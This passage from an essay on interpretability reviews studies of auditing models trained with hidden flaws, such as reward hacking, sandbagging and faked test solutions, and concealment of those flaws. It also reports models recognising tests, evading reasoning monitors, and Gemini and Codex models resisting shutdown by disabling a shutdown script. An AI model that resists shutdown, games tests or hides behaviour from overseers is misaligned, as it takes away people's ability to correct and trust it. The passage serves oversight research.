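Even with access to a network's internals, researchers may not be able to tell which component produces a behaviour. They can measure exactly how much an output changes when they disable one component, but if two components can each produce the same behaviour, disabling either one may change nothing, as with the applicant who had two warning flags.

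By this standard, some output analysis does better than many explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that a benchmark answers an identifiable question, how well a model performs on a particular set of tasks, and they call benchmarks "arguably the simplest form of interpretability". A bias audit answers a similar kind of question about groups. The answer explains less than an account of the mechanism would, but it is easier to get right.

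### A model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text in the same way as the rest of its output, and training can change what it contains, so it may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

Méloux and colleagues cite research in which such reasoning typically didn't match what the model had computed. Training could make the mismatch worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to avoid shortcuts or to take them without mentioning them. Someone who read only the model's reasoning couldn't tell which had happened.

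A model's written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. When it has a motive to, the model can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning, but it then does worse on hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore be most useful on tasks too difficult for the model to do without it.

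An investigator can test a model's written reasons as hypotheses. If the model's written reason for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, she can add experience to the application and run it again. If the model still rejects the applicant, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

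## Do tools that look inside a model find problems that behavioural tests miss?

An explanation of a model is hard to check when nobody knows the true answer. Researchers can get around this with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. If investigators with one set of tools succeed more often than those with another, the tools are probably the reason.

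### Games with human teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential game of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, or getting high scores in training by methods its developers didn't intend, and then trained it to hide this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to rank the tools they used, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Success also depends on the type of flaw. In another game from 2025, investigators tried to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough, and that simple methods that read the models' internals weren't reliable either.

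### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can play the game as often as researchers like. They made copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 and planted one of 14 behaviours in each. The behaviours included flattering every user, slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases.

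The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure.

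The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation and set that model's instructions, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The investigator made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 on each model.

Several of the tools use only inputs and outputs, but in unusual ways. In text completion, the investigator drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My hidden goal is", and lets the model finish. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. The researchers also made a version of each tool in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts at once.

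Five tools used the model's internals. One was a sparse autoencoder, and two steered the model's activations, one towards honest answers and the other towards confessions. The fourth, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and shows which next words they already make likely. The fifth, an activation oracle, is a separate model trained to answer questions, in ordinary language, about another model's activations.

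| What the investigator had | Uses internals? | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with the helper | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with the helper | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with the helper | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and records from an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

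The three best tools all worked from the models' outputs. Steering models towards honesty did harm because it often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

Whether the other internal tools helped depended on how the researchers trained the models. The next table compares the average for all five internal tools with the result for chat alone.

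| How the model learned the flaw | Training against confessions | Effect of adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points |

These averages include honesty steering, so they understate what the better internal tools can do. But the tools that used only outputs also had trouble with the hardest models. When a model had learned its flaw from conversations and had received the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

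Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. Those models had learned to continue documents about their own flaw, so they were likely to produce similar material when the investigator gave them raw text to continue. This was close to reading the training data, where Bob found the fault in Casper's parable. A real developer would seldom train a model on written descriptions of its faults, so this tool may do less well on ordinary models.

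Without the helper, text completion, user sampling and prefilling found the flaw in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, no better than chat, so the results also don't show that outputs are a better source of evidence than internals. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. The effort put into the tools therefore mattered at least as much as the kind of access, and a more capable investigator might get more out of all of them.

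One group of models criticised proposals to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessions, the investigator found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 each with text completion and prefilling with the helper.

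The other group gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. User sampling helped to find this, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, but no internal tool helped. The investigator then claimed to work at different companies and noticed the favouritism. With the weaker training against confessions, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations.

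Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the investigator ignored it. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the flaw.

### Models with a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, set a narrower task. They trained three families of models to use information while denying that they had it. Models in the first family gave hints about a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") but never said it. Those in the second gave advice suited to a man or to a woman while denying that they knew the user's gender. Those in the third followed an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into letters and digits, without revealing it.

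A smaller language model, told what kind of secret to look for, then had to guess the secret from a single exchange, with or without a tool's output. It got one guess if the secret was the word or the gender, and five if it was the instruction.

Prefilling and user sampling were the most effective methods. When the researchers began the answer with "My secret is:" or a similar opening, the guesser succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the encoded instruction. The secret word was much harder to guess, and nearly every method failed when the prompt asked for it directly. Training had suppressed the English word so strongly that the researchers did better when they asked for it in another language.

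Internal tools also improved the guesses, though by less. The researchers had to decide which of a sparse autoencoder's many features to show the guesser, because some features are active in almost any text. They ranked each feature by

score = average activation × log(1 ÷ d)

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 10 but is active half the time, and another has an average of 4 but is active once in a thousand. With natural logarithms, their scores are about 6.9 and 27.6, so the rare feature comes first even though it is weaker.

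As a check, the researchers took the same kind of information from the original models, before the training that gave them secrets. This did not help the guesser, except with the encoded instruction, where it helped slightly because the original model could already decode some Base64. The result shows that the tools were detecting the secrets themselves. The check is similar to the comparison with random networks that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

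Direct questions posed another problem for the internal tools. A model can refuse to reveal its secret without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of it. Access to a model's internals helps only if the model is computing the relevant information at the time.

In an earlier draft of the study, one result for internal tools looked much better because the researchers had trained the secret-word and gender models on small, specialised datasets. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the tools unrealistically good at finding the word. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. The way researchers plant a flaw can therefore affect how well a tool appears to find it.

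Outsiders may not be able to use the best-performing methods. Prefilling and user sampling don't require access to weights or activations, but they require control over the raw text the model receives, which is more than an ordinary chat window allows.

### What the winner knows

An investigator wins these games by naming the behaviour or the secret, and doesn't have to explain how the weights produce it. For example, "It favours Russia in discussions of policy" is a winning answer whether the investigator got it from a feature, a completed document or a lucky tenth guess.

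Defenders of the narrow view could therefore accept every result above without changing their definition. Even if sparse autoencoders had outperformed behavioural tests, that would not have proved that anyone understood the model. In the AI regulation case, the investigator got the topic from the autoencoder but identified the flaw from the model's answers.

The results weaken the practical argument that if a model has been trained to hide something, only its internals will show it. All of these models had been trained to hide their flaws, and the tools that used only outputs found more of them than the tools that looked inside.

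### Flaws that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether internal tools could identify the cause of odd behaviour that had arisen on its own. The researchers collected 30 model responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A language model flagged anything unexpected, and an agent then tried different edits to the prompt to find the cause.

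In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 to explain a program containing a function that picks random whole numbers using two settings named "max" and "min". With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the settings "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

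The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. A second language model then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use a tool that looks inside the first model, up to five times.

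One of the tools was a natural-language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its first part turns a set of activations into a written description, and its second part tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve information about the activations, but training doesn't directly reward the description for being true or easy to understand.

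The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
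| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The researchers found no improvement when they tried more or fewer tool calls, used different prompts, or repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus said more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

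In one of the failures, a user asked what goals people set on Twitch, a video-streaming site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default wouldn't matter. But changing it removed the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had leaned towards the right answer.

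The descriptions usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output included the causal link in only 3. This may explain why such tools do better in auditing games. When researchers plant a flaw by narrow training, the activations often contain a concept that is unrelated to the conversation, and an investigator can win by noticing it. In the natural cases, the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place and the investigator has to work out which of many ordinary details matters. Karvonen and colleagues therefore warn that success on planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise say that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

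This is the best evidence so far on whether reading activations helps explain ordinary behaviour, partly because the researchers had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail. Three of the four helped create the natural-language autoencoder.

The test only allowed tools that read activations, though. The researchers excluded steering and ablation because they come too close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. The failure therefore doesn't apply to model tweaking done as an experiment, or to research that traces a calculation through the weights. The researchers also included only behaviour with a clear cause that they could isolate by editing the prompt, and the tools might be more useful for behaviour without such a cause.

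A mechanist could object that the test measures the wrong thing. Karvonen and colleagues say that by "explanation" they mean a claim about behaviour that can be tested by editing prompts, not an account of the model's internal computation. That definition is close to Woodward's standard. But if understanding a network should help people predict what it will do, as Sharkey and colleagues suggest, a tool that doesn't improve anyone's predictions has not yet provided much understanding, even if it reads the activations accurately.

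Supporters of the tools sometimes make the more modest claim that they can suggest ideas for other methods to check. To examine this claim, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to a cause, such as faulty training data that made a model answer an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models listed the correct cause among their first three in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that it is often easier to think of the right cause than to show that it is right.

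The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved greatly, and did about as well as Opus 4.8. Then the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on records of Llama's behaviour, and Llama on records of Qwen's. Each model's behaviour was predicted as accurately by the other model as by itself. A model's account of its own behaviour may therefore be useful, but in this experiment it was no more accurate than another model's account.

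### How developers use the tools

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason to look inside a model is that outputs are becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read its reasoning may miss more. Lindsey wants monitors that inspect activations directly. The team also investigates incidents in which models have done harm or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and it often needs to know what a model was "thinking" or which details of the situation influenced it. Editing the prompt can help identify those details, but there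 may be no simple edit that reveals an unwritten thought.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's safety report on that model, describes using tools that look inside the model to investigate questions such as whether it had recognised a test without saying so, or was considering how a grader would judge it. Nobody knows the true answers, and Anthropic hedged most of the findings. The same was true of the card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

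Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 in which the natural-language autoencoder indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. Their results in an auditing game were also better than the studies above would suggest. Agents with the autoencoder did better than agents without it on one deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the training data.

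Developers want to know whether a model recognises a test without saying so, because this could make behavioural tests misleading. Vohra and Ravikiran had the same worry about their fairness tests, which the models usually recognised. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of whether models respect warnings, in which the models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The difference seems to depend partly on what a model takes the test to be about. So even if an internal tool correctly shows that a model recognised a test, the developer still has to compare the result with the model's behaviour in real use to tell whether it was too good or too bad.

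## Does it matter which practices are called interpretability?

Developers often investigate a model by combining edited prompts, tests of its outputs and tools that examine its internals. They can do this without deciding which of these methods count as interpretability. Some philosophers and researchers think nobody needs to decide. Others worry that a loose label could lead people to rely on the wrong evidence.

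### Interpretability as a means to other ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability should not be a requirement in itself. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her reasons. People often call a system interpretable if its users can understand it, without specifying whether users should understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the prediction.

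Krishnan also separates causes from justifications. A description of a person's neurons firing won't show whether she had a good reason for her answer. Likewise, a description of the steps inside a neural network, or even a very simple model, won't show whether its output is justified. Anyone can follow every step from postcode to decision in the lender's Model 1, but the lender would still have to show that a postcode is a fair ground for refusing a loan.

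Her main argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as fairness or reliability, which they can often reach in another way. In a passage that Casper quotes in *EIS II*, she writes that the focus on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" because it treats one possible solution as the problem. The hospital program that underestimated Black patients' needs is an example. The researchers wanted it to choose patients fairly, and they reduced the bias by changing what it learned to predict, without describing its calculations.

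Krishnan's argument works best when someone can state the goal and test for it directly, and less well when the person affected needs an explanation. CK, the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract, wanted an explanation as a means of contesting that decision. No test of group outcomes could have replaced it, because she couldn't have learned from approval rates whether the agency had used her data correctly. According to Pedeferri, Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

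### Are the tools interchangeable?

Casper goes further. He once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but he then stopped caring about definitions. *EIS II* puts the following findings on the same level:

- The model handles 85% of the data correctly.
- Someone removed 90% of the weights, and performance fell by only 2%.
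- The training data has a particular bias, so the model probably has it too.
- Certain neurons and weights seem to be responsible for a particular behaviour.

He considers all of these valid insights if they help an engineer learn or do what she wants, and he calls interpretability tools "entirely fungible" with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging models.

"Fungible" is too strong a word for these findings, because they answer different questions. A £10 note is fungible because any other £10 note buys the same things. An engineer can't work out which weights to edit from an accuracy of 85%, or how often the model is right from a list of neurons. Similarly, the lender needs the audit to find the gap of 18 percentage points and a postcode swap to find which model produced it.

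This objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that engineers should judge methods by the same standard when they serve the same goal. Casper seems to care most about this claim. He objects to separate standards, which would give a difficult study of neurons credit for a result that Bob could get by looking through the training images.

Two readers of Casper's post raised problems. One asked for examples of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) that would not count as interpretability. Casper replied that little of it was different enough to be excluded, except for most work on specifying the right goals for a system. A term that covers nearly all useful work can't help anyone choose a method, but Casper doesn't intend it for that purpose.

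The other reader compared interpretability research to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in almost every way but deserved a gentler standard because they were promising. This is a fair reason to fund research before it produces useful results, but not for an auditor to rely on an immature method today.

### Judging methods by results

In December 2025, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing a practical goal, finding a "proxy task" that measures progress towards it on current models, and trying the simplest methods first. They describe this approach as broader than mechanistic interpretability, but add, "Semantics are unimportant here."

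One of their reasons is disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which they worked on for much of 2024. At first they judged the autoencoders by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activations with them. The error fell, but they couldn't tell how small it had to be before the autoencoders became useful. They learned more by trying them on specific tasks. For example, they expected classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The autoencoders were more useful for finding ideas that nobody had thought of.

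Another reason is that simple methods have sometimes been enough. The team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down by disabling the shutdown script. The model was solving a series of maths problems and had been warned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they edited the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

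The researchers used only inputs and outputs, but they formed a hypothesis and tested it by changing the supposed cause. Their result meets Woodward's standard for answering "why". The result may not apply to every model, though, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the opposite case, where researchers needed access to the model's internals but very little understanding of them. Anthropic's tests found misaligned behaviour in 0% of cases, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how researchers compared the model's activations on prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to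 about 8%.

The 8% is also an imperfect measurement, because the subtracted difference could have contained something related to misbehaviour. The intervention would then have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it happened.

Although they call semantics unimportant, they do offer a definition, which classifies work by both its method and its purpose.

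| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses weights or activations | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering Sonnet 4.5 during tests |
| Uses only inputs and outputs | Black-box interpretability, such as the shutdown investigation | Standard machine learning |

The team used to work only in the top left cell and now works in every cell except the bottom right. By this definition, the shutdown investigation was interpretability and the Sonnet 4.5 work was not, even though only the Sonnet 4.5 work involved looking inside a model. A bias audit belongs in the bottom row. It would count as interpretability if the auditor was trying to explain the model's behaviour, but probably not if she only wanted to measure it.

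However, purpose is a poor guide to what someone has achieved. An auditor may try to explain a gap and fail, or find its cause by accident. The proxy tasks are a stricter check because a method can fail them, but they can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test made up of such admissions but miss every liar who avoids making them.

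### What a loose label might cost

Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but they don't think it makes defining interpretability a waste of time. They describe a confusion in medicine that could affect which systems hospitals use. Many people assume that a more accurate network has to be more complex, that a more complex network is less explainable, and that nobody can judge whether to trust a system without an explanation. Doctors then seem unable to judge whether to trust the most accurate systems, which is odd, since accuracy ought to count in a system's favour. Some people conclude that developers should prefer simpler systems to more accurate ones.

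Erasmus and colleagues argue that people confuse explaining a network with understanding the explanation. If they are right, careless use of these words could lead a hospital to choose a worse diagnostic system. But people can correct that mistake without deciding whether a bias audit counts as interpretation.

A more direct risk of the broad view is that people may mistake a passed audit for an understanding of the model. Suppose an investor asks the lender whether its model is interpretable. The lender has retrained the model until its impact ratio reached 0.80, and it says yes because it has audited the outputs. On the broad view, that answer could be true, but the investor might wrongly infer that somebody at the company knows what the model relies on, when the engineers only counted approvals.

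The tests of Sonnet 4.5 show that a passed test can be badly misleading. Someone who took the 0% result at face value would have thought the model never misbehaved. Anthropic's researchers avoided this mistake by asking what the result depended on, and a narrower definition of interpretability wouldn't have helped them.

The narrow view carries the opposite risk, that people may accept an explanation in place of a test for harm. The lender could publish every step of Model 1's calculation, which would make the model interpretable by almost any definition, without ever measuring the gap between the groups. A strict definition might even make this easier if "interpretable" sounds like a mark of quality, because customers could assume that an interpretable model must be fair.

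Both risks are plausible, but it would take data to find out how often either label misleads people. The law mostly avoids the problem by specifying what evidence companies must provide. New York City's audit law requires selection rates and impact ratios, and the US credit rules require specific reasons for a refusal. A company can't satisfy either requirement by calling something else interpretability. Customers and investors could also protect themselves by asking what the lender measured instead of whether its model is interpretable.

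### Interpretation as evaluation

Lee and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that interpreting a model can be a way of evaluating it if the resulting claims meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a test could prove it wrong, reproducible if it holds across repeated runs and unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if it specifies what the model will do in new conditions. Engineers could use falsifiable claims to repair known faults, reproducible ones to detect bad reasoning behind acceptable outputs, and predictive ones to anticipate failures.

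They illustrate the need for this with a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Popular datasets for the task contained accidental clues, so a model could often answer correctly after reading only one of the sentences. Later research found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on these clues, so finding clues in the data wasn't enough to show that a model used them.

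Lee and colleagues also describe a success with concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then base their decisions on those concepts. One such model assessed knee X-rays significantly better after experts edited its predictions. But experts have to choose the concepts, and their choices don't transfer easily to other tasks.

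No family of methods that they assess meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable? | Reproducible? | Predictive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention, which shows how much weight a model gives to each part of its input | No | No | No |
| Probing of activations | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These are broad judgements about whole families of methods, so a particular study could do better or worse. But the standards are useful, and they don't require a claim to be about a model's internals. Some output analysis meets standards that popular internal methods fail to meet. One example is the claim that Model 1 will approve a refused applicant if she moves to a favoured postcode. A single query could prove it wrong, anyone who repeats the query will get the same answer, and it predicts a decision that the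 lender hasn't made yet.

The approval gap does less well, because it may not predict next year's gap if different people apply.

None of this makes an audit an interpretation, because even if some interpretation is evaluation, not all evaluation has to be interpretation. The three standards help people decide how far to trust a claim about a model, whether or not the work behind it is called interpretability.

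### Does it depend on the question?

Perhaps the dispute has no general answer because a finding may explain one thing and not another. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) notes that several researchers had already argued for defining interpretability in relation to a particular person or task. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same plot of feature importance and disagree about whether it explains anything. The usual measures of an explanation, such as faithfulness, assess its relation to the model and give little indication of whether it answers a particular person's question.

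The paper proposes keeping a record of each decision in which several legitimate questions get separate, labelled answers, and in which any differences between the answers stay visible. For someone in group B whom Model 1 refused, the record might include the following:

| Who is asking | Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | What would have got me the loan? | A favoured postcode, but not a higher income | Edits to her application |
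| An engineer | What does the model use? | Only the postcode | The model itself |
| A regulator | Do the groups get different results? | Yes, 60% of group A and 42% of group B get loans | All 1,000 decisions |

Each answer is correct, but none would satisfy the other two people. The table also shows a limit of the proposal. The regulator's answer depends on other people's decisions, so a record based only on this applicant's case couldn't provide it.

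Erasmus and colleagues deny that an explanation has to satisfy anyone, but their account still requires a particular fact to explain, and "she was refused" is a different fact from "group B was refused more often". Their position is compatible with the one above if the question determines which fact needs explaining, and the model and the data determine whether the answer is correct, regardless of whether the questioner likes it.

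Some computer scientists would treat interpretability methods as diagnostic tests. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone without enabling a doctor to understand the patient's overall health. Researchers would likewise ask whether a method can detect a particular fault, such as a model recognising tennis rackets by the people holding them, rather than whether it makes a model interpretable. They could check this on models deliberately trained with and without the fault.

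Treating audits and input perturbation as diagnostic tests suits them well because it judges them only on the job they are for. But such tests are most useful to people who already know something about what might be wrong, as when a doctor orders an X-ray because she suspects a fracture. The explanation methods that researchers tried on X-rays with hospital tags had the same limitation. This limitation is a reason to still want a more general understanding of a model.

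### Disagreements that don't depend on the word

People can test whether they disagree only about a word by restating their dispute without it. Instead of asking whether the audit interpreted the lender's model, they can ask whether it measured the gap between the groups and whether it showed which inputs caused the gap. It did the first but not the second. Both sides can agree on that, so their remaining dispute is about the word "interpret".

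Researchers still disagree about how much to invest in understanding mechanisms. Four days after the DeepMind announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding networks. He argues that this matters most when rival hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as they might if a model were scheming against its developers. He compares working without access to the mechanism to looking for a bug by printing out one value at a time, and working with it to using a debugger, which lets programmers see many of their wrong assumptions at once.

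He also distrusts repairs that nobody understands. People sometimes fix software by switching settings on and off until it works, and then don't know when it will break again. The lender's retraining is a repair of this kind.

Leo Gao sees progress towards full understanding. In a 2022 study, it took more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, to account for one simple behaviour in a language model. His team now accounts for behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models trained specially to be easier to read. He admits that every existing method still scores zero by the strictest measures. Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters.

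A commenter on Leo Gao's post doubted that the goal was achievable, because a large model contains far more detail than one person can hold in mind. The commenter argued that to be certain of even one answer, someone would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If researchers settled for answers that were more reliable but not certain, the commenter couldn't see how their work would differ from pragmatic interpretability.

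The disagreement also affects which tools developers should trust to detect deception. Casper denies that mechanistic methods are uniquely useful for this. Results from the auditing games support him so far, but only for flaws that researchers had planted. Lindsey worries that written reasoning is becoming less informative, and notes that OpenAI has reported such a decline between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The shutdown investigation began with Gemini's written reasoning. If a later model resisted shutdown without writing down why, researchers could still edit its prompt, but they would have to guess what to change.
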